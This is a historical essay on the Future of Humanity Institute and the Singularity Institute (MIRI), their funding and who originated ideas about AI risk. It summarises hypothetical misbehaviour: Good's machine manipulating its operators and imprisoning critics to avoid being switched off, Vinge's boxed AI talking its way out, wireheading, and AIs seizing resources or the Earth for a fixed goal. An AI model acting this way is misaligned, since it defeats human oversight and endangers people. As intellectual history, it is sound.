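By 2010 the enhancement work was winding down. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI kept growing until it replaced the rest of the book and became *Superintelligence*. In January 2011 FHI held its first conference devoted to AI. Demis Hassabis, from the newly founded DeepMind, gave a talk, and attendees received an early manuscript of Bostrom's book. FHI then hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 to do technical research on AI safety.

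Sandberg says members of FHI had discussed the danger from AI for many years before it became part of their academic research, and Bostrom's earlier papers support this. But AI risk was then a personal interest of Bostrom's, and FHI as an organisation did not make it a priority until about 2011. Organised work on the subject had begun before FHI opened in 2005. The Singularity Institute published a book-length treatise on making AI safe in 2001.

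### The money

Martin's school gave FHI £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, or about £186,000 a year. The total was less than 2% of what Martin had given Oxford. The Singularity Institute, which had no university behind it, took in nearly $915,000 in 2010, or close to £600,000 at the exchange rate of the time. The comparison is rough, because FHI had some other income and didn't have to build an institution from nothing, but it suggests that FHI was not the richer of the two.

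The Oxford Martin School's publications disagree about when its support ended. *The Future of Humanity Institute* says that direct funding ended in 2012, while *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* gives 2015. Sandberg's figures mostly resolve this. The first grant ran out in 2012, but the school then provided another £1.2 million, covering 2012 to 2014, for a programme on the impacts of future technology, which Bostrom also directed.

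According to Sandberg, 60% of the institute's funding from 2005 to 2016 came from the Martin School, 20% from the insurance company Amlin and 20% from private donors. He lists £2.5 million from the school, £0.9 million from Amlin and £0.76 million from individuals, which fits these shares fairly closely.

The division can't cover all of FHI's funding, though. In 2015 FHI researchers won $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute, another organisation concerned with existential risk. That was worth over £1 million, more than the total listed for private donors. Either Sandberg left out grants to particular researchers or most of that money arrived later. The European money for ENHANCE is also missing.

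Amlin, a reinsurance company, wanted help with the risk created by insurers' reliance on the same few models. Most insurers use these models to estimate their losses from hurricanes and earthquakes, so an error in one could hit much of the industry at once, as shared mistakes about mortgages hit the banks in 2008. From 2013 the institute worked with Amlin on this risk and on the biases of people who rely on such models, and in 2015 they produced a system for scoring the risk. Sandberg thinks the work was useful but "not a natural fit".

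The Singularity Institute relied on Thiel and on enthusiasts who already accepted its arguments. FHI depended even more on one man, Martin, but his money came through a university school that also funded unrelated work. FHI could take money from Martin and Amlin without having to convince them that AI was dangerous. The Singularity Institute's donors could fund exactly the research they wanted, while FHI had to write papers on cognitive enhancement and insurance but could publish them under Oxford's name.

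FHI's private donors might have been more like the Singularity Institute's, but most are anonymous. The *Timeline* lists three unnamed philanthropists and the Bright Horizons Foundation for 2008–2009, and about ten private gifts between 2008 and 2010. Without the names, we can't tell how many people gave to both institutions.

The two sets of donors eventually overlapped. After *Superintelligence* made Bostrom famous, Open Philanthropy became FHI's most important funder, with grants of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. It also gave heavily to MIRI. The second grant to FHI was the largest donation the Faculty of Philosophy had ever received, but much of the money went unspent because the faculty couldn't process enough appointments and later froze hiring.

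### What the two institutions did together

Bostrom was already an adviser to the Singularity Institute when FHI opened. The two institutions' first large joint venture was the blog *Overcoming Bias*, which began on November 20, 2006, and was about why people reason badly and how they might do better. The *Timeline* credits Hanson with starting it, while Sandberg describes it as part of FHI's outreach. Both descriptions are reasonable, since Hanson was an associate of FHI, which supported the blog.

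An early version of the blog Overcoming Bias lists 21 contributors. At least seven came from the transhumanist network: Bostrom, Hanson, Yudkowsky, Sandberg, Hal Finney, Carl Shulman and Peter McCluskey, who had helped with the first FAQ. The list also includes three of FHI's philosophers, Roache, Shackel and Guy Kahane, and economists such as Justin Wolfers who had no obvious connection to FHI or the transhumanists. Yudkowsky was now writing alongside academics while still working for the Singularity Institute. LessWrong grew out of the blog in February 2009. FHI sponsored the new site, but FHI staff wrote little there.

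*Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Oxford University Press published in 2008, brought the same people into an academic book. Bostrom edited it with the astronomer Milan Ćirković, who had commented on the second version of the FAQ. The chapters cover asteroids, nuclear war, totalitarianism and nanotechnology, among other threats. Yudkowsky wrote two of them, one on cognitive biases and the other on AI, which he had been circulating in draft since 2006. Hanson and Hughes also wrote chapters. FHI held a conference on the subject that year, where Yudkowsky spoke. His warning about AI therefore appeared alongside warnings about other disasters, most of which already had their own experts.

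Bostrom and Yudkowsky later wrote a paper together on the ethics of AI, published in 2014. According to *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, their collaboration "symbolised the entrance" of Yudkowsky's ideas into academia, but those ideas had already entered it in 2008 through his chapters for Oxford University Press, which Bostrom edited.

The paper also took up an old transhumanist concern, the moral status of machines. *The History of AI Rights Research* (Harris, 2022) discusses the paper alongside the World Transhumanist Association's founding declaration, which supported the well-being of all sentient beings, including "artificial intellects". In 1998 Bostrom had asked the Extropians to help him make such ideas academic. In 2014 he and Yudkowsky were writing about them for an academic audience, and their employers no longer had to describe the work as transhumanism.

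## Which ideas credited to Yudkowsky or Bostrom had other sources?

By 2014 most people who knew these ideas had learned of them through Bostrom or Yudkowsky, but many of the ideas were decades older. Luke Muehlhauser pointed this out while he was running the Singularity Institute. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, posted as lukeprog (2012), he compiled a timeline of arguments from 1863 to 1993 about AI as a possible catastrophe, and remarked that they had not appeared "all at once in the minds of a Few Great Men".

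Muehlhauser had little to gain from finding predecessors for his best-known colleague, which makes him a fairly good witness. But a timeline can only show that someone wrote something first. He was looking for passages that resembled ideas he already knew, and a search like that through 130 years of books will usually find some, whether or not anyone in the 1990s had read them. Having an idea, naming it, arguing for it at length and making it known are also different contributions, and whoever made the idea known often gets credit for the rest.

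### The intelligence explosion

Good had the idea by 1959, though historians usually quote his 1965 paper. He wrote in 1959 that a good enough machine could design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that it might lead to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race. The important thing, he wrote, would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". His earliest clear statement of the mechanism therefore included the danger and a rough idea of the remedy, which is a good deal more than his 1965 remark about a docile machine.

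Others had come close to the idea. In 1949 the mathematician John von Neumann told an audience in Illinois that above a certain level of complexity, automata could build others more complex than themselves, and that the process could become "explosive", though he was talking about complexity rather than intelligence. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and eventually take control, but he expected them to improve by learning. In fiction, John W. Campbell described a self-improving machine in 1935.

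Good kept working on the problem. In 1970 he proposed an association to study the consequences of superhuman machines, and hoped people would thoroughly discuss the safeguards by 1980. He thought switching off the power might not work, because the machine could recommend well-paid older men as its operators, who wouldn't worry about losing their jobs, and replace them with robots. It could also have its opponents ridiculed and later imprisoned. He concluded that people should watch the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians. In 1982 he suggested that people might have to build the machine first and then ask it to solve the philosophical problems that kept them from building an ethical one. The young Yudkowsky had a similar hope. Bostrom thought in 2003 that people could leave many moral questions to a superintelligence, but only if they had first given it the right top-level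 goal.

Vinge did more than anyone to popularise the idea of an intelligence explosion, through his 1993 essay and his 1992 novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, in which a superintelligence threatens a galactic civilisation. The essay also contains the argument behind Yudkowsky's AI-box experiments. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked up by people who think a million times more slowly. Over a few years, he argued, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to release. Yudkowsky turned this argument into a demonstration, which Bostrom cited in 2003 as preliminary experimental evidence.

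Yudkowsky probably argued for an intelligence explosion at greater length than anyone before him. He and Hanson debated it on Overcoming Bias in 2008, and the book that collects their exchange runs to more than 370 pages. Half the credit for the book belongs to Hanson, who thought Yudkowsky was wrong and wrote chapters such as "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans".

### Machines that do exactly what people asked

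A machine can cause a disaster by pursuing the goal its makers gave it if that goal isn't what they wanted. Readers now tend to associate this worry with Bostrom, who called it "perverse instantiation", or with Yudkowsky.

The idea that a machine can do harm by pursuing the purpose people gave it had appeared in fiction by 1947. In Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands*, robots whose rule is to serve people and guard them from harm interfere with every part of human life and lobotomise anyone who resists. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, gave a direct warning in 1960. He wrote that if people use a machine they can't interrupt in time, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

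The philosopher Laszlo Versenyi took the argument further in 1974. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to harm a human being or let one come to harm. Versenyi argued that a robot could obey this law only if its makers also gave it an almost infinite knowledge of what is good or bad for people in every conceivable situation. A robot built and programmed exactly like a human might manage as well as people do, but it would be much less useful as a robot. His argument is close to the later view that even careful builders will probably fail, though he wasn't writing about a machine that improves itself and takes over the world.

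In 1984 Marvin Minsky gave a similar warning in an afterword to Vinge's story *True Names*. He thought that the more freedom people give a servant to choose how to carry out their wishes, the more accidents they should expect. The book that converted Yudkowsky to the Singularity, *True Names and Other Dangers*, was a later collection without the afterword, so he may not have seen Minsky's warning.

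Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their standard textbook, also credit Minsky with an example in which an AI takes over the Earth's resources to build computers that will help it settle the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in mathematics. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, used a version in which the AI converts the whole solar system and exterminates humanity. He attributed the story to an imaginary sceptic and tried to answer it. He argued that it disturbs people because everyone in the audience, including the sceptic, can tell that the result is unfriendly, and that if builders could give an AI the understanding behind that judgement, they might not need to compromise on its design. His answer has the same gap as his earlier wager, since understanding the judgement wouldn't make a machine act on it.

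### The paperclip maximiser

The best-known example of a machine with a disastrous goal is an AI designed to make as many paperclips as possible, which turns the Earth and everyone on it into paperclips or factories. The press generally traces the example to Bostrom's 2003 paper. Business Insider's *A seemingly benign viral game about paperclips reveals why AI could be a huge danger to humanity*, for instance, traces the game's premise directly to that paper.

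Bostrom first used the paperclip example to show that a superintelligence could have a completely arbitrary goal and resist any attempt to change it. Later in the paper he used it again to explain how such a machine might come about. A "well-meaning team of programmers" makes a big mistake in designing its goals, and the machine begins converting "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories. In his notes, Bostrom credits Yudkowsky for the idea of friendliness and Vinge and Hanson's symposium for the Singularity, but he gives no source for the paperclips.

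The earliest surviving text that mentions paperclip-making AIs is by Yudkowsky. On March 11, 2003, he told the Extropians that the hostile AIs he had in mind might have no admirable qualities apart from "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He didn't introduce this as a new idea, and he may have been repeating something his readers already knew or just picking a silly object. Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that began on July 28, and it appeared on his website about a week later. He must have written it some time before the conference, so Yudkowsky's lead of four and a half months doesn't show that he thought of paperclips first.

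Yudkowsky remembers an older and fuller message. He said on a podcast in 2018 that the idea was his as far as he knew, and in February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find the email in which he first described an AI whose goals end up favouring tiny molecules shaped like paperclips. Nobody seems to have produced it. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), Yudkowsky and Anders Sandberg both said in an online debate that January that they might have originated the example. Sandberg was on the Extropians list in the 1990s and worked with Bostrom for many years, so he could have suggested it to Yudkowsky or Bostrom. But he was recalling events from more than two decades earlier, and nobody has found an early message by him about paperclips.

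Versions of LessWrong's wiki entry *paperclip maximizer* differ on who came up with the idea. An early version says Bostrom described the machine first, a later one traces it to conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky in about 2003, and a still later one traces it to Yudkowsky on the Extropians list. Editors also renamed the entry "squiggle maximizer", because Yudkowsky had by then said that people misunderstood the example. Most readers think it is about outer alignment failure, in which people give an AI the wrong goal. Yudkowsky says he meant inner alignment failure, in which people give an AI one goal and its internal processes arrive at another.

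Bostrom's paper clearly fits the usual reading. A message that Yudkowsky sent to SL4 in February 2004, while arguing with another subscriber, Keith Henson, mostly fits it too. Henson had supposed that a machine that thought about what paperclips are for might switch to plastic ones, then to report covers, and end up making magnetic media. Yudkowsky asked why any of that would matter to a mind that wanted only paperclips, and added that people who want something else "should not build a paperclip optimization process". He seems to be describing a machine whose builders chose its goal. He could still have had the other failure in mind in an earlier message that is now lost.

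In Hanson's 1998 symposium, nearly five years before Yudkowsky's message about paperclips, Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only goal was park benches. He therefore has the better claim to the idea of an AI that pointlessly makes one product, whoever first chose paperclips as the example.

### Existential risk

People had worried about human extinction, including extinction by machines, long before Bostrom's 2002 article. In 1863 Samuel Butler predicted that machines would become the dominant beings on Earth and recommended destroying them all immediately, though he may not have been entirely serious. In Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.*, robots kill everyone except one man. Moravec wrote in 1988 that intelligent machines "threaten our existence", and listed them alongside deadly viruses, asteroids, alien invasion and the expansion of the sun.

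Philosophers had also discussed why extinction matters. Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99% of people, because it would also destroy humanity's entire future. John Leslie's 1996 book *The End of the World* covered the science and ethics of human extinction.

Bostrom grouped extinction with the permanent loss of humanity's potential and called both "existential risks". Parts of the idea of permanently lost potential were also old. The people in *With Folded Hands* survive but have no future of their own. In 1966 Maxwell Cade argued that any country led by a superior machine would dominate the others, forcing them to hand themselves over to machines too, until one authority ruled the Earth. Bostrom later called a world under a single authority a "singleton".

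Good had considered a world in which machines replace people and carry on a complex society with nobody conscious to enjoy it. He gave that world a value of zero and thought it better than many human societies, where he believed the misery of most people had made the total negative. The machine world would probably count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition.

Bostrom's contribution was therefore mostly a way of comparing dangers. An asteroid, a machine dictatorship and an engineered virus have little in common physically, and different experts study them. Putting them in one category lets people ask which is most likely and which should get the next pound of funding, as FHI and its donors later often did. Bostrom deserves the credit he usually gets for this, but others had already noticed that humanity could die out.

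### Differential technological development

In the same 2002 article, Bostrom recommended slowing the development of dangerous technologies and speeding up that of beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. He called this "differential technological development", and people still credit him with both the name and the principle.

Muehlhauser thought Yudkowsky had the idea before Bostrom. The policy chapter of "Creating Friendly AI" has separate sections on regulation, relinquishment and "selective support". Yudkowsky marked the first two with a minus sign and the third with a plus. Selective support resembles Bostrom's idea because choosing which research to support is a way to change the order in which technologies arrive. But the section is less than a page long and belongs to a document about AI, whereas Bostrom was offering a rule for all technologies.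 Yudkowsky published part of the idea first, and Bostrom named and generalized it.

The question of which technology should come first is older than either text. Moravec argued in 1988 that people had little choice but to hurry towards intelligent machines, despite the threat, because a bigger and more capable culture is better at surviving other disasters. Yudkowsky's *Plan to Singularity* described AI as in a race with nanotechnology. Bostrom ended his 2003 paper with nearly the same argument, that if nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive the dangers of both technologies. He concluded that the safest course was probably to create superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". Yudkowsky and Bostrom both had links to the Foresight Institute, whose members had been discussing the dangers of nanotechnology since the 1980s, so neither had to come up with this comparison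 alone.

### Giving machines a conscience

Yudkowsky may have heard one argument for ethical machines at "Confronting Singularity", the weekend gathering in Palo Alto in May 2000 where he discussed starting an institute. J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist and Senior Associate of the Foresight Institute, discussed a draft of *Ethics for Machines* (Hall, 2000) with people there. Eric Drexler strongly recommended the final version when it came out, and Foresight asked its readers in *"Ethics for Machines" paper* whether the work should become a book. Hall also thanked Drexler and Greg Burch, an Extropian whose essay on ethics he cited.

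Hall began from the prospect that people would soon be the "lower-order creatures". He thought it useless to program machines to treat humans as a special case, because the machines would be clever enough to find the loopholes or reprogram themselves. They needed an ethics as valuable to them as to people. He compared morality to grammar, arguing that people are born with a capacity to learn moral codes, and that the codes that spread are those that make groups prosper by getting members to act against their immediate interests. An intelligent machine would see the advantage of such a code and keep it. Hall called building "superhuman sociopaths" a "blatantly stupid thing to do", but he was optimistic about the alternative and thought people had a duty to build machines morally better than themselves if they could.

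The weak point is the claim that a machine would want to keep its conscience. Moral codes help creatures that need each other's cooperation, and a machine much stronger than everyone else might not need it. Bostrom gave a better argument three years later. A mind whose top goal is X will not willingly change into one that wants Y, because it would then be less likely to achieve X. Similarly, someone who tries to become a person who wants to hurt you is not really your friend. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on the machine needing cooperation, but it applies equally to a machine that wants to make paperclips and one that wants to be kind.

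Hall wrote that there had been "virtually no research in machine ethics at all". But his bibliography lists at least three papers on it, including James Gips's "Towards the Ethical Robot", and Mitchell Waldrop had used the phrase "machine ethics" in a 1987 article. Bill Hibbard, another early contributor, suggested in *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines* that machines would learn to handle conflicts between people by simulating human social life in detail. An academic field formed later, and Anderson and Anderson's *Machine Ethics* (2011) introduced it as "a new field of research".

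Machine ethics and the study of AI risk developed largely separately. Researchers in machine ethics mostly wrote about machines with modest abilities, such as robots that have to follow ethical principles in their work, while Yudkowsky's "Friendly AI" was meant for machines that rewrite themselves. Yudkowsky developed the subject further than Hall, but neither of them originated the general idea of designing machines to be moral.

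### What Yudkowsky and Bostrom added

In 2012 Muehlhauser listed nine problems that Yudkowsky had tackled in "Creating Friendly AI" and that writers on machine ethics had not. He was comparing the treatise only with work on machine ethics, and by his own timeline Good, Turing, Moravec and Vinge had already written about the first three problems, which were self-improving AI, AI as an existential risk, and a very fast takeoff. The other six were how an AI's goals relate to the way it acquires and stores them, "wireheading", "subgoal stomp", "external reference semantics", "causal validity semantics", and selective support, which is a brief section of the treatise.

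Yudkowsky's best claim to originality in 2001 lies in the other five, which concern the design of a mind. In wireheading, an AI takes control of its own reward signal instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. In a subgoal stomp, a minor goal overrides the larger one it was supposed to serve. Wireheading was already familiar from experiments on animals' brains, but Yudkowsky treated it as one of several ways a goal system could fail, and tried to design a system that would avoid them all.

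He proposed the two kinds of "semantics" as repairs. Under external reference semantics, an AI treats its current description of a good outcome as evidence about something it might have got wrong, so a programmer's correction is useful information rather than an obstacle. Causal validity semantics lets the AI examine how it came to have a goal and discount the goal if the cause was a programmer's mistake.

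Yudkowsky illustrated why this might help with an imaginary planet where two parties fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. A friendly traffic controller should find out which side is safer and use it, even if its programmers belonged to the party that was mistaken. The example is helpful but too easy, because everybody on the planet shares the same final goal. Many real moral disputes don't reduce to a question of fact. The treatise also contains nothing close to a working design.

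Yudkowsky's other main contribution came in 2003, when he told Hibbard that well-meaning builders would probably destroy the world by accident. Others had also doubted that intelligence guarantees kindness. Yudkowsky recalled in 2004 that people on the Extropians list had "bugged" him about his belief in benevolent superintelligences. But Good had left the outcome open, Versenyi had not described a runaway machine, and Bostrom had treated an unintended goal as a serious mistake that builders might make. Yudkowsky combined these ideas and argued that people should expect disaster.

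Muehlhauser also found "Creating Friendly AI" frustrating. He called it disorganised and complained that Yudkowsky had invented his own vocabulary, writing about "supergoals" where others wrote about final goals, and never mentioning utility functions. The glossary takes up 46 pages, while the appendix on relevant literature, which includes films and novels, takes up about one. Muehlhauser named 34 earlier works that Yudkowsky could have cited, including three papers by Good, Cade's book and Versenyi's article.

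Yudkowsky disagreed. In January 2006 he wrote that he hadn't neglected the major works on the topic, because as far as he could tell there were "no existing major works to cite". Whether Muehlhauser's list refutes him depends on how narrowly the topic is defined. Several of the 34 works are general books on AI or probability, and Good's papers are short. None of the 34 seems to be a long study of how to design the goals of a self-improving AI, so on that narrow question his claim was defensible in 2001.

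By 2006 Yudkowsky's statement was harder to defend. Hibbard had published a book, *Super-Intelligent Machines*, in 2002, and Yudkowsky had spent much of the following May arguing with him about how to make such machines safe. Yudkowsky could reasonably have thought the book was wrong, but he knew it was about his subject. If the topic was the danger of superhuman machines in general, his statement was false. Good had described the danger in 1959, and in 1970 he had asked for an organisation to study it. The references in "Creating Friendly AI" would not have led a reader to those papers.

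Bostrom was better at crediting other people, at least in 2003. Much of his contribution was to give scattered ideas definitions, short arguments and references, which made them easier for philosophers and other academics to discuss and use. In a 1997 paper, he proposed "a new type of philosophy" that aims to predict the future, with superintelligence as one of its subjects. He also named three of the six ideas discussed here: perverse instantiation, existential risk and differential technological development.

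| Idea | Earliest text found | Who named it | Who argued for it at length | Who made it known | Who usually gets the credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Good, 1959; Campbell's fiction, 1935 | Good, 1965 | Yudkowsky, with Hanson arguing against | Vinge | Good, sometimes Yudkowsky |
| Harm from literal goals | Williamson's fiction, 1947; Wiener's warning, 1960 | Bostrom, as "perverse instantiation" | Yudkowsky and Bostrom | Bostrom | Bostrom and Yudkowsky |
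| Paperclip maximiser | Yudkowsky, March 2003; park benches in Bostrom, 1998 | Unclear | Bostrom | Bostrom | Bostrom, though Yudkowsky and Sandberg may have a claim |
| Existential risk | Butler on extinction by machines, 1863 | Bostrom, 2002 | Leslie on extinction; Bostrom on the wider category | Bostrom | Bostrom |
| Differential technological development | Yudkowsky's "selective support", 2001; a related argument in Moravec, 1988 | Bostrom, 2002 | Bostrom | Bostrom | Bostrom |
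| Ethical design of machines | Asimov's fiction, 1942; Good, 1959 | Waldrop for "machine ethics"; Yudkowsky for "Friendly AI" | Hall, then Yudkowsky | Asimov; later Anderson and Anderson among academics | Yudkowsky for Friendly AI |

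## How did a group become one or two founders in later accounts?

Muehlhauser's history recovered many forgotten authors, but it also helped reduce the group that came after them to a few names. For the 1990s, he listed nine people who had posted to the Extropians list or SL4. He counted five of them, Hanson, Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Sandberg and Goertzel, among the leading thinkers on AI risk in 2012. The other four included Thiel and Assange, whose place on such lists is doubtful. He then wrote that he had to cut his review short and would focus on Yudkowsky, Hanson and Bostrom, three of the many important figures. He apologised for giving Yudkowsky the most space, explaining that they worked together.

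### Three headings

Few later writers have been as open as Muehlhauser about whom they chose and why. He gave Yudkowsky about twenty paragraphs, Bostrom ten and Hanson four, but the headings probably mattered more than the length. He put the whole history of the Singularity Institute under "Eliezer Yudkowsky", including Emerson's appointment, Thiel's money, the Summits and his own arrival as director. Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong appear under "Nick Bostrom". Anyone who skimmed the page would see three men, and only a close reader would learn that other people had run the organisations.

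Muehlhauser's account of the institute's founding goes from three people to one in consecutive sentences. He first writes that Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel discussed launching an organisation with Yudkowsky in May 2000. He then writes that in July "Yudkowsky formed the Singularity Institute" and began full-time research. Muehlhauser was telling the story of Yudkowsky's career, so he described the founding as something Yudkowsky did. He can't have been hiding the other two, since he had just named them.

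Some readers on LessWrong objected to the tone. One laughed when they reached Yudkowsky's name as a heading. Another thought it premature to raise him to "the pantheon of history", suggested naming the section after his contributions instead, and warned that such treatment was why people accused the site's members of worshipping him. A third compared the piece to a school textbook, with Muehlhauser criticising "Creating Friendly AI" as a teacher might criticise George Washington's battle plans. But another reader said that such a concrete summary had reduced their hero worship of Yudkowsky by 20% to 40%.

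Muehlhauser seems to have revised his text in response to the comments, which quote wording it no longer contains. He had called the young Yudkowsky an "exceptionally bright kid" and now calls him "a bright kid". He had ranked the work on decision theory that grew out of LessWrong among the "most advanced" anywhere and now ranks it among the "most interesting". A reader also complained that Muehlhauser had presented a 2010 paper by Yudkowsky as a summary of what the group had worked out together, when Yudkowsky had written about his own results. The text now separates Yudkowsky's results from the group's, so in this case Muehlhauser had given the group too much credit.

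One reader asked Muehlhauser to call Vinge a professor of computer science as well as a novelist, because people so often dismissed AI risk as science fiction. Muehlhauser apparently ignored the request, since the surviving text still describes Vinge only as a novelist. The request is unusually direct evidence that somebody wanted the history to sound more respectable, but it came from a reader.

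### From founders to funders

Wikipedia's article on the institute has changed in a similar way, and other websites copied it at different stages. Readers can compare a blog's copy from April 2011, *Singularity Institute*, with a later one on a Hungarian university's server, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The later copy must date from August 27, 2018 or afterwards, because it lists that day as the date an editor last checked one of the references.

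| Version of the article | Founders | Role of Brian and Sabine Atkins |
|---|---|---|
| November 2005 | Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins | Brian is a founder; Sabine is missing |
| April 2011 | Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins | Both are founders |
| August 2018 or later | Yudkowsky | Both provided "funding" |
| Late 2026 | Yudkowsky | Both provided "funding" |

The list of founders grew before it shrank to Yudkowsky alone. In the last two versions, he founded the institute "with funding from Brian and Sabine Atkins". The editors kept the Atkinses' role as funders, which is not well documented, and dropped their well-documented role as founders.

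The current article isn't consistent, either. Yudkowsky is a "co-founder" in the introduction, the "Founder" in the summary box, and the only founder in the history section. Many volunteers edit the page, so one of them may have corrected one description without noticing the others.

Transhumanism faded from the article more gradually. In 2011 the page belonged to a series on transhumanism, whose menu also linked to extropianism, the Foresight Institute and several cryonics organisations. Its editors wrote that the institute's early money had come from "transhumanists and futurists". By 2018 both the menu and that phrase had gone, but the article had two other references to the network. Editors wrote that Yudkowsky "had been involved in the Extropian group", and that in 2005 scientists in the field were mostly unworried about superintelligent machines, "but a group known as transhumanists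 were expressing concerns".

An undated copy at LittleSis, a database of links between powerful people and organisations, names a single founder but omits the clause about the Extropians. The late 2026 article also omits the worried transhumanists. It keeps the first half of the sentence that mentioned them, which says that scientists largely ignored the danger, and the footnote citing a New Yorker profile of Bostrom. Without the second half, a reader will naturally conclude that Yudkowsky's institute was alone in taking the danger seriously. The article now mentions transhumanism only when quoting a newspaper's description of the first Singularity Summit as the movement's "coming-out party".

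The older wording had its own error. In 2011 the article said the founders set out to develop "safe" AI, but their original purpose was to speed AI up. Later editors corrected this, though they dated the turn towards risk to 2005, four years after "Creating Friendly AI". The correction also made the history more personal, because a change of purpose has to be explained by somebody changing his mind.

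The copies don't show who made these changes or why. Someone was checking references on August 27, 2018, and may have rewritten the account of the founding then, but that is a guess. The references suggest that editors were simply following published sources, as Wikipedia expects them to. In July 2010 an editor had added a notice asking for more citations. By 2018 the sentence about the founding had three, all to articles from 2014 and 2015, when Bostrom's book was bringing AI risk to a wide audience. Journalists writing about the institute by then had good reason to start with Yudkowsky, who was still there and still arguing about AI risk.

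Other sites now repeat the short version. Google's summary panel, which draws on Wikipedia's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, lists one founder, as does the entry on the page of the same name in Longterm Wiki, a reference database. On March 31, 2026, an AI model checked the Longterm Wiki entry against a source and marked it only partly correct because the source listed three founders.

People closer to the institute have mostly named all three founders, as MIRI does in the history on its own website. EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists the Atkinses first, though perhaps only because the names are in alphabetical order, and Timelines uses the same order. This makes it hard to argue that MIRI wrote its co-founders out. They were left out by people further from the institute, who were summarising other summaries.

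MIRI says it was the first organisation to "advocate for and work on" the alignment of superintelligence "as a technical problem". That is probably true, mainly because the claim covers alignment only as a technical problem. In 2012 Muehlhauser had asked more broadly when anyone had finally created the association that Good wanted in 1970 for discussing superhuman machines. He offered two answers, the Singularity Institute in 2000 and the Extropy Institute in 1991.

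### What FHI counted as its own

In FHI's final report, written as the institute closed in 2024, Sandberg credits ideas to the institution rather than to individuals. He introduces the report as an oral history that will be neither unbiased nor complete. Near the end, he writes that many basic concepts "originally invented at FHI" have become almost commonplace, and he lists twelve of them.

By Sandberg's dates, three of the twelve ideas are older than FHI. He traces existential risk and differential technological development to Bostrom's 2002 paper. The third is "astronomical waste", the argument that every delay in settling the universe means that an enormous number of possible good lives are never lived, but that reducing the risk of extinction matters even more than settling it sooner. Elsewhere in the report, Sandberg calls the 2003 paper on it "pre-FHI".

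A fourth concept, exploratory engineering, means using established physics to work out what machines that nobody can build yet could do. Sandberg writes that Drexler pioneered it at FHI, but also that Drexler joined in 2011. By then Drexler had been analysing nanotechnology this way for decades. "Whole brain emulation", also on the list, is a more technical name for uploading, an old interest of the Extropians. FHI has a much stronger claim to most of the other concepts, such as information hazards (true information that does harm when it spreads) and the unilateralist's curse.

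"At FHI" may just be loose shorthand for "by someone who was later at FHI", since Bostrom invented several of these concepts and founded FHI. But it changes where the ideas seem to come from. Bostrom published the 2002 paper in a journal that his own transhumanist association had started. Sandberg cites the journal by its later name, the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which doesn't show that connection. A reader would reasonably conclude that the concept of existential risk originated at Oxford, rather than in a movement whose members had been arguing about extinction by email.

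Before describing the research, Sandberg concedes that his account "may look like claiming credit" and explains that FHI was often not the only early actor. He writes that it had a broad network of associates, many of whom did most of the work of building the new fields. He also advises future institutes to look for good research outside universities, including in networks that have not yet organised themselves, a description that fits the Extropians, though he never names them.

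They don't appear in the appendices either. In all 92 pages, transhumanism comes up only in the caption to a photograph of a 2023 panel discussion and, in some form, in the titles of two books. Yet many people from the old network are there. Hanson is a research associate, Ćirković is a long-time associate, and Wei Dai, who used to debate with Yudkowsky on SL4, is a guest at a 2016 workshop on cryptography. James Hughes appears in a photograph from the 2008 conference on catastrophic risk. The caption gives his name and the event but omits that he and Bostrom had run the World Transhumanist Association together. Readers meet these people as friends of FHI and can't tell that several had known each other for years before it existed.

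Sandberg gives people inside the institute much more credit. He includes a tribute in which Bostrom says the administrators made "heroic efforts" to keep the institute running and are "an important part of the story". One of them, Tanya Singh, sometimes worked 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks.

Another name appears only in the last appendix. Sandberg's caption to a picture of a notebook page says that Heather Bradshaw-Martin, then at the Uehiro Centre, "helped set up the institute". The page lists her ideas for its name, and he is glad that she and Bostrom chose the right one. The main text gives Bostrom as the founder and doesn't mention her. *The Anti-Catastrophe League* credits only Bostrom with the name. Accounts of FHI can evidently leave out a nearby colleague as well as a mailing list.

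### A footnote and a missing reference

In the main text of his book, Tom Ough introduces the transhumanists as "vitamin-popping free spirits" whom the young Bostrom emailed and met in his limited spare time. He acknowledges in a footnote that they deserve a much fuller treatment than he can give them, and recommends Elise Bohan's doctoral thesis as a "rollicking history of this group". Bohan later joined FHI, and her book on humanity's transhuman future is one of the two titles in Sandberg's report.

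The endnote that should cite Bohan's thesis reads only "Ibid.", which refers to the source in the previous note, Bostrom's paper on whether people are living in a computer simulation. A reader who tries to follow up the transhumanists is therefore led back to Bostrom. This is surely an accident, because the next endnote, for a quotation about paperclips, also wrongly leads to the simulation paper.

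Two pages later, Ough writes in a similar footnote that he can't do justice to Yudkowsky's "singular mind" there, but he promises to return to him later in the book. He had no room for either Yudkowsky or the group at that point, but he gave Yudkowsky a later chapter and only recommended further reading on the group.

Ough introduces the Extropians in the chapter when he explains how Bostrom knew Sandberg. He says that both belonged to this online community, that Yudkowsky did too and often corresponded with Bostrom, and that other members helped to start cryptocurrency. The paragraph is accurate, and a careful reader could reconstruct a good part of the network from it, but it serves as background to a job interview.

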